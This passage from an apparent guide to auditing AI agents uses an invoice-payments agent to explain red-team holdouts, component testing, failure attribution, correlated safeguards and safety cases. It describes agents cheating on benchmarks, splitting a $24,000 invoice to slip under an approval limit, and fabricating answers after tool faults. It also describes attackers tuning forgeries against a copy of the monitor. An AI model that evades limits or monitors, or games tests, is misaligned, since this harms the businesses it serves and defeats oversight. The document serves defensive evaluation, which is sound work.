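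Organisers therefore keep some material back. The 4,700 attacks belong to a private test, and *Adaptive Adversaries* gives competitors 10 scenarios for practice and scores them on 21 others. Organisers can also write new situations for every test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that try to find ways to correct known faults in models. The project used fixed benchmarks and also Petri, with instructions to invent a new situation each time rather than reuse a familiar one. This precaution was sensible because about 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs involved cheating, sometimes by building training data that imitated the benchmark. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and marked the results, so it could miss the same type of harm at both stages.

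Gray Swan repeats its competition with new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and a further contest against harnesses that companies sell. Repeated rounds keep the attacks current but make it harder to tell whether agents are improving, because the attackers and scenarios change along with the models. Running the old attacks alongside the new ones helps to distinguish changes in the models from changes in the attackers and scenarios.

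An auditor can do something similar on a small scale. Suppose the red team has 60 working attacks on the payments agent and gives the developer a random 40. After the fix, the agent resists 39 of those 40 but only 12 of the 20 that the auditor kept. The developer has mostly taught the agent to recognise the examples. The auditor will need new attacks to check the next fix, because even discussing which of the 20 still worked would help the developer train against them.

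## What does testing an agent's parts separately show?

After the developer's fix, eight of the 20 attacks that the auditor had withheld still fooled the payments agent. The next step is to find out whether the model, the monitor or another part let them through. An *end-to-end test*, which runs the assembled agent on a whole task, shows that the agent failed but often not why. A *component test* examines one part on its own. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) compares end-to-end tests to integration tests in ordinary software, and component tests to unit tests. It notes that few agent evaluations test components.

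Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends starting with the whole system, because a model with high benchmark scores can still fail after a company adds its own data, filters and tools. It advises testers to use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. If the system does badly, they test components and read logs to find where it fails. A leak of private data, for instance, might occur in a tool call or in the final reply, and each needs a different fix. The guidance adapts the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also recommends testing components mainly when the outputs are poor.

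That order works for faults that show up in the outputs. But if the spending-limit check doesn't cover payments in yen, testing the agent on thousands of invoices in dollars will never reveal the fault, so an auditor has good reason to test some parts regardless of the outputs.

### The parts of the payments agent

| Part | What a tester can check alone | What depends on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
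| Model | Whether it reads the right total from 500 saved invoices | Whether it notices at step 15 a mistake it made at step 5 |
| Instructions | Whether two rules contradict each other | Whether the model still follows them after forty emails |
| Retrieval and memory | Whether a search for Harlow Print finds its record | Whether the model takes its own old note as confirmation |
| Tools | Whether the payment tool sends the amount it receives | Whether the model gives it the right amount |
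| Permissions | Whether the agent's login can edit supplier records | Whether several permitted actions add up to a harmful one |
| Safeguards | Whether the limit check rejects $10,001 | Whether the agent finds a way around the check |
| Human approval | Whether a held payment waits for an employee | Whether employees read what they approve |

Most entries in the last column concern what one part does with another's output. Testers can design tasks around these handovers. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends scenarios in which one agent can get the right answer only if another has passed on a particular fact. The same idea works inside a single agent. Suppose an email from Harlow Print asks the company to pay only half the invoice until the printers work. If the search finds the email and the agent still pays in full, the error came after the search.

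### Five methods and the access they need

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Checking ordinary code | The code, or a way to call it directly |
| Feeding the agent faulty tool replies | Control over the replies, and full transcripts |
| Starting from a saved midpoint | The record up to that step, a copy of the environment, and a harness that can resume |
| Replacing or removing one part | Permission to reconfigure and run the agent |
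| Scoring each stage of a recorded run | Full transcripts and the correct answers |

To test the spending-limit check, an auditor lists some amounts, writes down the result the policy requires for each, and compares it with what the check returns. The list should include exactly $10,000, a cent either side of it, a negative amount, an amount in yen and an empty field. The same input always gives the same result, so one call per amount is enough, and a thousand calls take seconds. A thousand runs of the whole agent at 23 cents each would cost $230.

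A test of permissions needs both actions that the rules allow and actions that they forbid. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment permissions, has five levels. The loosest allows payments of up to $50,000 to anyone, so no recipient can be wrong. The strictest allows no payments, so any completed transfer is a failure. Only the middle three levels, which name the allowed recipients, can show whether a system distinguishes permitted from forbidden payments.

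Testing the agent's response to a faulty tool takes longer because the model has to run. The tester picks a task that the agent normally completes, intercepts and replaces one tool reply, and lets the run continue. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) used three faults that gave the agent an error message and one silent fault that returned a reply in the right format with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. In the payments agent, a silent fault might change a purchase order from $4,200 to $5,600.

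Some planned faults never take effect because the agent doesn't call the affected tool. In that experiment, removing a tool had no effect in 29% of trials. Suppose a tester removes a tool in 100 runs, and the agent tries to call it in 71 and recovers in 30 of those. The recovery rate is 42%, but it appears to be 59% if the tester also counts the 29 unaffected runs as successes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* left such trials out. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) also compares each disturbed run with a clean run of the same task, since the agent might have failed even without the fault.

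Agents often handle these faults badly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faulty tools. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs, and 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Typically the agent accepted the bad data immediately and based its answer on it. But agents don't always get the information they need to notice a fault. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true value in time, too late or not at all. If the payments agent never sees a second source for the purchase order, its failure to spot the false $5,600 is weak evidence that it was careless.

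A tester can study one decision by restarting a run from a saved midpoint. The tester restores the mailbox, the database and the record of the run as they stood at step 15, just after the agent found the altered bank account, and lets the agent continue 50 times. Each continuation takes about five steps instead of 20, but the cost falls by less than three quarters because the model still has to read the earlier steps. The tester should let each run finish. According to *Voice Agents* (2026), a test that checks only a proposed tool call is evidence about how the agent forms calls. Such a test doesn't show whether money moved. A new model might also never have reached the saved point, since the steps before it come from an earlier run.

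Replacing or removing a part shows how much it contributes to the assembled agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that adding a monitor that checked the agent's claims against the tools' output raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%. Preventing the model from writing out its reasoning increased fabricated answers by 8.3 percentage points. The tester has to keep everything else the same, and what that includes depends on the question. According to *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), someone comparing models should keep the instructions, memory and harness the same, while someone comparing complete agents should let these differ because they are part of what each developer built.

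A tester without access to the parts can still change the agent's situation one detail at a time. Cherep, Singh and Maes argue for such tests in *Position*, their paper on behavioural tests, because agents can earn the same score in different ways. One payments agent might compare every account number with the supplier's record, while another accepts any invoice with a familiar layout. Both would do well on last year's invoices, but the second may refuse a genuine invoice if the tester changes only the layout, or pay a fraudulent one if only the account number changes. In one study they describe, researchers intercepted web pages before they reached shopping agents and altered prices, ratings and small cues meant to influence the choice. The agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers were.

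### AgentAudit

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) built *AgentAudit* under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The software scores each stage of an agent's recorded run. The agent first attempts a task in a simulated setting, such as a bank or a mailbox, while the software records its plans, tool calls and replies. Ten evaluators then score the record from 0 to 100, using fixed comparisons where possible and an AI judge for the rest. Each also gives a confidence value.

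| Evaluator | Question about the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Did the task stay as the employee set it, despite any injected text? |
| Planner | Were the planned steps logical and efficient? |
| Memory | Did it recall the right facts about Harlow Print? |
| Tool selection | Did it choose the tools that the task needed? |
| Tool invocation | Did it give the payment tool the right account and amount? |
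| Tool correctness | Did the supplier database return the true record? |
| Alignment | If it agreed to a harmful request, how did it justify this? |
| Tool faithfulness | Did its final report match what the tools returned? |
| Security | Did it resist six kinds of attack? |
| Execution integrity | Did it take needless or unexpected steps? |

Comparing two of these scores can help locate a fault. If the database returns the wrong amount and the agent repeats it, the tool is at fault. If the database returns $4,200 and the agent reports $1,200, the model is at fault. Two further modules use the ten scores, one to label the agent's behaviour and the other to identify the stage that caused a failure.

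Nag and colleagues ran five models once on each of nine tasks, 45 runs in all. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own.

| Model | Average score | Safe and correct | Unsafe compliance | Safe through incompetence | Partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
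| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | – | – | – | – |

The labels are useful because a simple pass mark wouldn't show why an agent ignored a thief's instructions. If it ignored them because it couldn't work the payment tool, it may obey them after an upgrade. Nag and colleagues give no labels for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mostly failed because it couldn't use the tools properly.

The gap between the top two models is weaker evidence than it looks. A very low score for security, faithfulness or execution integrity caps the whole run's score at 30, and GPT-5 hit that cap on two tasks. On the other seven tasks, GPT-5 averaged 95.0 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.6. Each model ran each task only once, so two unlucky runs could account for nearly all of the gap.

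Some labels also contradict the scores. The trip-planning task contained no attack, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 and 90 on it. Yet *AgentAudit* labelled both runs "unsafe compliance", which it defines as understanding a malicious instruction and carrying it out.

Nag and colleagues didn't check the tool's explanations of failures against faults they had planted or against human judgements, so its accuracy at finding causes is unknown. An auditor could measure this by corrupting the supplier database in 50 runs and counting how often the tool identifies the database as the cause. Until somebody does, *AgentAudit* is convenient for choosing which transcripts to read, but the causes it reports need checking.

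### How an agent can break a rule when every part works

Suppose an employee must approve any invoice above $10,000, and a genuine $24,000 invoice arrives from Harlow Print. The agent can split the payment, as it did with the $12,000 invoice, even if the spending-limit check has passed every component test.

| Step | What the agent does | What the parts do |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Requests a payment of $24,000 | The limit check correctly rejects it |
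| 17 | Requests $8,000 | The limit check and the monitor accept it |
| 18 | Requests $8,000 | Both accept it |
| 19 | Requests $8,000 | Both accept it |
| 20 | Records $24,000 as paid | The ledger balances |

Each time, the monitor finds a real supplier, a confirmed account and an amount below the limit. The payment tool sends exactly what the agent requested. No employee has approved the invoice, although every part did what its tests required.

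*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and it makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each purchase is within the first limit, but together they exceed the second by $20. A more accurate check of single purchases wouldn't catch this, because the check doesn't receive the day's total. The paper's examples are invented and most of its authors work for an AI governance company, so it shows how such failures arise but not how often. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes the same gap in rules that check one transaction at a time.

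The obvious fix is to keep a running total for each invoice. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, checks the size of each payment and also the agent's daily, weekly and monthly totals. These totals include money that the agent has reserved but not yet spent. If they counted only completed payments and the bank processed payments overnight, the total would still be zero when each of the three $8,000 requests was checked. According to *ActWithin* (2026), the existing payment protocol AP2 already provides for cumulative budgets, but somebody still has to work out how its count of approved payments relates to the payments that go through.

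New rules can create new problems. *AESP* allows a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so a permissive emergency policy could allow a payment that the everyday policy would block. A limit on each supplier's daily total would stop the three payments, but it would also hold up two legitimate invoices for $6,000 that arrive on the same day.

A check can also run too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that requires a manager to review any customer with past losses above $250,000. When the check runs, the recorded losses are $210,000, so the case passes. A later document then adds $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000. In this case, the remedy is to repeat the check on the final figure.

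The auditor can test the repaired limit check alone by giving it sequences of payments instead of single amounts, but these tests won't cover every way to split a payment. For example, the agent might ask Harlow Print to replace the invoice with three smaller ones, each with its own number. The auditor also needs to run the whole agent on invoices above the limit and add up what the bank paid for each original order.

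### How well do component results predict whole runs?

Direct comparisons are scarce, but Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment with scientific tasks provides one. Claude Sonnet 5 made about a fifth as many tool-call errors as the largest Qwen model and needed less than half as many calls, but it closed a smaller share of the gap to the specialist models. Ranking the two models by tool-call errors would therefore have put the one that did worse on the tasks first.

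Testing parts separately can miss faults in how they work together. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a Llama model that used its tools' results behind one gateway (software that passes requests to a model) but ignored them behind another. The cause was how the model's chat template, which arranges messages into a single input, handled the developer's instructions. The usual tests of the surrounding code replace the model with prepared replies, so they pass whether or not the real model reads its tools' results.

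A part also receives different inputs inside the system than when it is tested alone. Suppose testers write 300 fraudulent payment requests and give them directly to the monitor, which catches 270, or 90%. They then send 300 forged invoices through the whole agent. The model refuses 280, and only the 20 most convincing forgeries lead to a payment request. The monitor catches ten of those, so its detection rate falls to 50% even though nobody has changed the monitor.

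Whole-agent tests avoid this problem but are harder to run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that they usually need a nearly finished system, realistic requests and a way to check side effects, such as changed files and database entries. Component tests need fewer resources, and tests of ordinary code give the same result every time. A failed component test is more informative than a passed one. If the limit check accepts ¥50 million, the company's safeguards have a flaw, however well the model behaves. A check that rejects every excessive amount shows only that the agent can't exceed the limit in a single payment.

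### Which step or part caused the failure?

Suppose the payments agent again confuses Harlow Print with Harlow Printing at step 5, and the monitor accepts the payment at step 18. One common definition of a failure's cause is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success, which here is step 5. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later part if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to, because the failure was still avoidable until then. By their definition, the monitor caused the wrong payment. Neither definition is wrong, so a developer who retrains the model and one who rewrites the monitor's instructions could both claim to have fixed the cause.

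People who label failed runs by hand often disagree. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) produced a widely used set of labelled failures called Who&When. Its labelling instructions allowed "some subjectivity" and told labellers to name one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. In *DoVer* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 of these cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In some of the uncertain cases, the system had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent had given a bad instruction and a second had carried it out badly.

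AI judges disagree too. *ReCast* (2026) asked three models to name the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed in about half the cases (766), and 384 cases went to people for review.

Later steps often look worse than the original mistake, so all three judges may agree on the wrong step. After opening the wrong record at step 5, the payments agent may get error messages, retry a search and contradict itself, while step 5 looks ordinary. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this with a method called SOAP. A language model reads the transcript, and SOAP uses that model's internal activity to give each step a suspicion score. It then measures how much each later step drew on earlier ones and passes part of the later step's score back to them. With a small Qwen model as the reader, SOAP picked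 the labelled step in 23% to 62% of cases across five sets of failures. The reader can be a different model from the one that failed, so an auditor could use SOAP without access to the agent's weights.

Access to the full record makes it much easier to find which part of an agent failed. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested AI methods on 220 failed runs. With complete records and the task's correct answer, the best method that only read the record identified the responsible component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. A method that could also rerun the system found the right step 33% of the time.

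Rerunning a failed attempt with a change tests an opinion about why it failed. *DoVer* goes back to the suspected step, changes the plan or an instruction, and lets the agents continue from there. In its main tests, this turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. The others remained undecided, for instance because the agents couldn't carry out the changed instruction.

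An auditor who tries this should also rerun from the same point without the change, since an agent may succeed the second time by luck. If the payments agent pays the right firm in 6 of 20 unchanged reruns and in 17 of 20 after the correction at step 5, the correction almost certainly helped. Other corrections may also work, since Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could each repair the same failure. The developer can then choose the cheapest. But an auditor can't determine from the reruns alone whether the developer or the customer was responsible, because they show what would have prevented the loss but not whose job it was to prevent it.

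### Retesting after an update

The parts of an agent change at different times, so the developer and auditor need to know which results still hold.

| Change | Results that still hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The company raises the limit to $15,000 | Supplier searches | The limit check, and whole runs with invoices near the old and new limits |
| The developer replaces the model | Code checks of the limit and permissions | Faulty tool replies, saved midpoints, the monitor and whole runs |
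| The harness presents tool replies differently | Checks of the tools' own code | Every test in which the model reads a tool reply |
| The company moves the supplier database | Code checks of the limit | Supplier searches, and whole runs that use them |

The monitor is on the list for a new model, even though it hasn't been changed itself, because the new model may make different mistakes or describe its payments more persuasively. The old detection rate therefore no longer applies. *AI Assurance* also recommends retesting every agent's instructions after each model update, because wording that worked for the old model may not work for the new one.

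Some evaluation software tracks such dependencies automatically. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes software that stores each score under a digital fingerprint. When an evaluator's definition changes, the software recalculates only the scores that depend on it. This works for rescoring old transcripts, but a new model has to be tested with new runs because the old transcripts can't show what it would have done.

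Singapore AISI advises evaluators to keep a *regression set*, a fixed collection of tests to repeat after changes. It also recommends listing failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and retesting until the developer has fixed each one. For the payments agent, the regression set should include the spending-limit amounts, the split invoice and every attack that has worked. Evaluators should replace saved midpoints from time to time, since they contain decisions that the current model might not make.

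Repeating the tests is fairly cheap, at $230 for 200 whole tasks with five runs each. Checking why a result has changed takes longer. If the agent passed a task in all five runs before an update but only three of five afterwards, somebody has to read the two failures and probably run the task another 20 times to find out whether the update made the agent worse.

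## Can results for the parts be combined into a judgement of overall safety?

An auditor may have separate results for the payments agent's model, monitor, spending limit and human approvers, but the company wants one answer about whether the agent is safe to use. Multiplying the results together can give an answer that is slightly too pessimistic or far too optimistic, depending on what the numbers measure.

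### Multiplying the steps of a run

Multiplying the success rates of 20 independent steps, each 99% reliable, gave the earlier figure of about 82%. The figure is higher if the agent can recover from mistakes. If it corrects half of them before they do any damage, only 0.5% of steps count as failures and the success rate rises to 90%. If it corrects nine in ten, the rate is 98%. The timing of mistakes also matters, because the agent may be unable to recall a payment. If it corrects 90% of the mistakes it makes in the first 17 steps but none in the last three, when it is sending the money, it succeeds in 95% of runs, and the last three steps cause nearly two-thirds of the failures.

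One mistake can also make others more likely, as when the agent opens the wrong supplier's record. Suppose a 20-step run fails only if it contains two or more mistakes. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, 1.7% of runs fail. If the first mistake raises that chance to 10% at every later step, 10.5% fail. Testing each step from a clean start would show a 99% success rate per step in both cases.

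A shared cause of failure can make a whole run as reliable as each of its steps. Suppose the agent fails only when the supplier database is down, which happens in 1% of runs and makes every step fail. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole run. If an auditor knows only that each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of a run without mistakes could be anywhere from 80%, if no run ever contains more than one mistake, to 99%, if all the mistakes fall in the same runs.

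The 82% is near the bottom of that range, so assuming independence is fairly cautious for steps that all have to succeed. For safeguards, where harm occurs only if they all fail, the same assumption can be dangerously optimistic.

### Two safeguards that each miss 5%

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of fraudulent payments, and the company adds a fraud filter that also misses 5%. If the two fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of fraudulent payments get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of layered defences that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and explains that miss rates multiply only when the layers fail independently.

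Without that assumption, the two safeguards might never miss the same payment, so that nothing gets past both. Or they might always miss the same ones, so that the second safeguard adds nothing. In general, if one safeguard misses a share a of fraudulent payments and the other misses a share b, the share that both miss is

at least max(0, a + b − 1) and at most min(a, b).

Statisticians call these limits, here 0% and 5%, the *Fréchet bounds*. The table shows what different degrees of correlation would mean for 10,000 fraudulent payments, using the same formula as for the two reviewing agents.

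| How the two safeguards fail | Payments missed by both |
|---|---|
| Never on the same payment | 0 |
| Independently | 25 |
| With a correlation of 0.30 | 168 |
| With a correlation of 0.75 | 381 |
| Always on the same payments | 500 |

The two middle correlations come from real safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises a test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The defences included text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal activity, and all seven protected the same open-weight model against an attacker that adapted to them. The researchers could measure the correlation for 15 pairs of defences, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. More attacks got past the defences together than multiplying their individual failure rates predicted. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* itself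 found that AI judges checking agents' actions also tended to fail together.

Safeguards can fail together without sharing any code, because some forgeries are harder to spot than others. Suppose 90% of forgeries are crude and each safeguard misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are skilful and each safeguard misses 41% of those. Each safeguard then misses 5% of all forgeries. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, 1.7% of all forgeries get past both, nearly seven times the 0.25% given by multiplying 5% by 5%. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions of a program also failed together more often than independence would predict.

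Difficulty seems to explain much of the correlation between AI safeguards too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a set of defences that all protected one model, and attributes 71% of the association to how hard it was to get each harmful behaviour from the model without any defences. The remainder was no larger than the variation between repeats of the same attack. The researchers had expected the defences to fail together because they all relied on one model, but their results don't require that explanation. The design of the test prompts, or the automatic grader that marked all the results, could also have produced some of the association. Settling the question would require testing the same defences on a different model.

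Thieves make the problem worse because they choose which forgeries to send. Suppose a thief gets a copy of the monitor and discards every forgery it catches. If the safeguards failed independently, 5% of the remaining forgeries would get past the fraud filter, but with a correlation of 0.75 between their failures, 76% would. As the thief refines the forgeries that fool both safeguards, a forgery that fools one becomes more likely to fool the other, and the joint miss rate rises towards the upper bound.

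It can even go above 5%. In the example with crude and skilful forgeries, a thief who sends only skilful ones gets 17% of them past both safeguards. The Fréchet bounds are correct, but they rely on miss rates for the tester's mixture of forgeries, and the thief has changed the mixture.

An auditor should therefore run both safeguards on the same forgeries and count how many get past both. By the rule of three, the auditor would need to test about 1,200 forgeries and find that none got past both to support a rate below 0.25%. The result would apply only to forgeries of that kind. Red-teamers should also attack the two safeguards together, because an attack tuned to one may fail against the other until somebody adapts it.

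A company can get more protection from a second safeguard by choosing one that fails for different reasons from the first, such as ordinary code, which persuasive wording can't affect. The same applies to methods of making the models themselves safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for using several methods because none is reliable enough alone, and examines whether they fail in the same ways. Tabassi and colleagues list as an open research question whether security in one layer of an agent can make up for a weakness in another.

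### Scorecards

Many companies would rather see a scorecard than a range of probabilities. Suppose an auditor scores two payments agents from 0 to 100 on five qualities:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Privacy | Record-keeping | Resistance to fraud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 98 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 20 | 81.2 |
| Agent B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 |

Agent A has the higher average even though it pays most of the thieves who try to fool it. Keeping excellent records of those payments does not prevent the losses.

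The company could give resistance to fraud more weight, but the result then depends on the weight it chooses. Each quality counts for 20% of the average above. If resistance to fraud counted for 22% and the others shared the rest equally, Agent B would win. No test can establish which weight is right. The company's insurer may care most about fraud, its suppliers about prompt and accurate payment, and its employees about the privacy of their email. A weighted average doesn't show this disagreement, and most readers never ask who chose the weights.

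Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by its worst score. Ranking the agents this way puts Agent B ahead but ignores their other scores. An agent with 79 for record-keeping and 99 for the other four qualities would rank below Agent B, and few buyers would want that ranking. The worst score also misses failures that occur only when parts act together. When the agent split a $24,000 invoice into three payments, the spending-limit check, the monitor and the payment tool could all have had perfect scores.

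It is better to publish the separate scores with a minimum for each. The minimums are value judgements too, but readers can see them and object. Meeting every minimum still doesn't establish that the parts are safe in combination.

### Combining proven guarantees

Computer scientists have a more rigorous way to combine parts, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part comes with a contract: if certain assumptions hold, the part guarantees a certain result. The parts fit together if every assumption is either another part's guarantee or a fact that somebody has checked. For the payments agent, three contracts could be enough to rule out one kind of theft:

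| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's check | Only employees can change the list of confirmed accounts | No money goes to an account missing from the list |
| Permissions on the list | The agent has no employee's login | Only employees can change the list |
| Password store | No employee puts a password where the agent can read it | The agent has no employee's login |

Together they guarantee that the agent can pay only accounts that an employee has put on the list. Because the argument includes no contract for the model, it still holds if the developer replaces the model. For a small piece of ordinary code, engineers can sometimes prove the guarantee mathematically, and the proof also covers inputs that no tester has thought of.

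The method is much less useful when safety depends on the model's judgement. Nobody can write a precise contract for "recognises a forged invoice", let alone prove it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect mathematical proof to be difficult for large general-purpose neural networks, since engineers already doubt its practicality for simpler software. Contracts can also be circular. A developer might let the model describe its payments loosely because the monitor will catch bad payments, while the monitor's test results hold only if the descriptions are accurate. Neither assumption then has independent support.

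A guarantee that each model is safe by itself may also not cover the harm that models can do in combination. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that somebody can divide a harmful project among several such models. A capable model that refuses harmful requests does the parts that are difficult but look innocent, and a weaker model that is less likely to refuse does the parts that are plainly harmful but easy. In the paper's experiments, combinations of models produced hacking scripts, insecure code and manipulative posts at much higher rates than either model alone.

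Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly well-behaved model can contribute to misuse without producing anything malicious. The harm could therefore still be possible even if the model is guaranteed to refuse every harmful request. The models being combined may belong to different companies, so an auditor who examines one developer's system would not see the combination. Jones and colleagues recommend extending red-teaming beyond single models.

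### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further. She argues that safety is a property of the interactions among a system's parts, including the people who run it, and that nobody can establish it by examining the parts alone. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. A standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines high above the surface, even though the legs and the software both worked as their designers intended.

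The payments company could drift into an accident in much the same way. After several attempted thefts, it makes the monitor stricter. Employees now have 100 held payments to review each day instead of ten, so they stop opening the invoices. Managers see that employees approve almost everything, conclude that the agent rarely makes mistakes, and let it pay larger suppliers. A few months later, an employee approves a large payment to a thief. The monitor held the payment, the employee approved it by the official procedure, and the bank sent the right amount to the account it was given.

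Leveson's method treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts map who or what controls each action and what information comes back. They then ask what happens if an instruction is missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for too long. If an employee has to approve a payment, for example, they would ask whether the approval could arrive after the bank had sent the money, or whether the employee could give it without seeing the invoice. This can reveal dangers before anyone runs a test.

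Experience with AI agents supports much of her argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model behaved in undesirable ways that pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an agent's results often emerge from interactions among models, tools, memory, people and other agents. It also notes that a safety standard for autonomous systems already covers dangers that arise from gaps in the specification rather than from broken parts.

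But Leveson's approach doesn't give the company a failure rate, and analysts can't be sure that they have found every dangerous interaction. The claim that safety can't be judged from the parts is also too strong for some harms. If the bank refuses to pay unconfirmed accounts, no interaction between the model and its memory can cause such a payment. An auditor can use contracts wherever a simple, enforceable rule blocks a harm, and a systems analysis to find harms that no such rule covers. The auditor will then have a proof, some test results, a red-team report and an analysis of how people work, but no formula for combining them into a judgement of overall safety.

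### A safety case for the payments agent

Engineers combine these different kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to offshore oil, cars, healthcare and tall buildings. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links a main goal to smaller goals and then to evidence.

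A short safety case for the payments agent could start from this claim: when the agent pays invoices from existing suppliers, fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 goes to a thief. The argument is that a thief can be paid only if the thief's account is on the confirmed list, and that it can get there only if an employee puts it there. Four subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
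| The bank refuses accounts that aren't on the list | The bank's code and 1,000 test payments | Every payment goes through this check |
| The agent can't change the list | A review of permissions and 200 hours of red-teaming | The agent never obtains an employee's login |
| Employees rarely confirm a thief's account | Testers made 60 false requests, and employees confirmed three | Thieves are no more persuasive than the testers and make one request per 1,000 invoices |
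| Somebody reviews the case after every change | The developer's contract and a log of past updates | The developer announces every update |

The employees are the weakest link. They confirmed 3 of the 60 false requests, or 5%. If there is one false request per 1,000 invoices, as the auditor assumed, about 1 payment in 20,000 would go to a thief, which meets the claim. But with only 60 requests tested, the true share confirmed could plausibly be as high as 14%. About 1 payment in 7,000 would then go to a thief, and the claim would be false. It would also be false if employees do confirm 5% but thieves make more than twice as many requests as the auditor assumed, which the company can't control.

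Writing the case out shows the auditor where more work would help. Another thousand test payments would hardly strengthen the case, because the bank's check is already the best-supported part. The company should instead require employees to phone the supplier on a number already on file before confirming a change. A second employee's approval would add much less if both rely on the phone number in the thief's email, because they would make the same mistake.

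The argument also needs testing. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend asking people outside the developer to look for *defeaters*, which are doubts that could undermine a safety case. One defeater here is that a thief could take over Harlow Print's own bank account, which is already on the list. The bank's check would pass and no employee would have to confirm anything, so the argument is false as written. The company would have to add a subclaim about genuine accounts that thieves control or narrow the main claim to exclude them. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers prioritise doubts by how much each would damage the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much work it would take to resolve.

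Even a sound argument leaves some risk that somebody has to accept. British safety regulation uses the principle of *as low as reasonably practicable*, which requires whoever is responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. The company could hardly justify skipping a five-minute call to a supplier that could prevent a $4,200 loss.

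### Passing confidence up to the main claim

The claim that fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 goes to a thief is about the agent, and an auditor can be more or less confident that it is true. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim to a forecast of sunshine, and the auditor's confidence to the forecaster's record, such as having been right in 19 out of 20 such forecasts. A developer can often gain confidence by claiming less. For example, it is easier to be sure that fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 goes to a thief.

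Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating confidence in a main claim from confidence in its parts. In the product method, the auditor multiplies the confidence levels. In the sum-of-doubts method, the auditor adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. They applied both to a small part of a safety case that an AI model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each:

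- Product: 0.993^7 ≈ 95%
- Sum of doubts: 100% − 7 × 0.7% ≈ 95%

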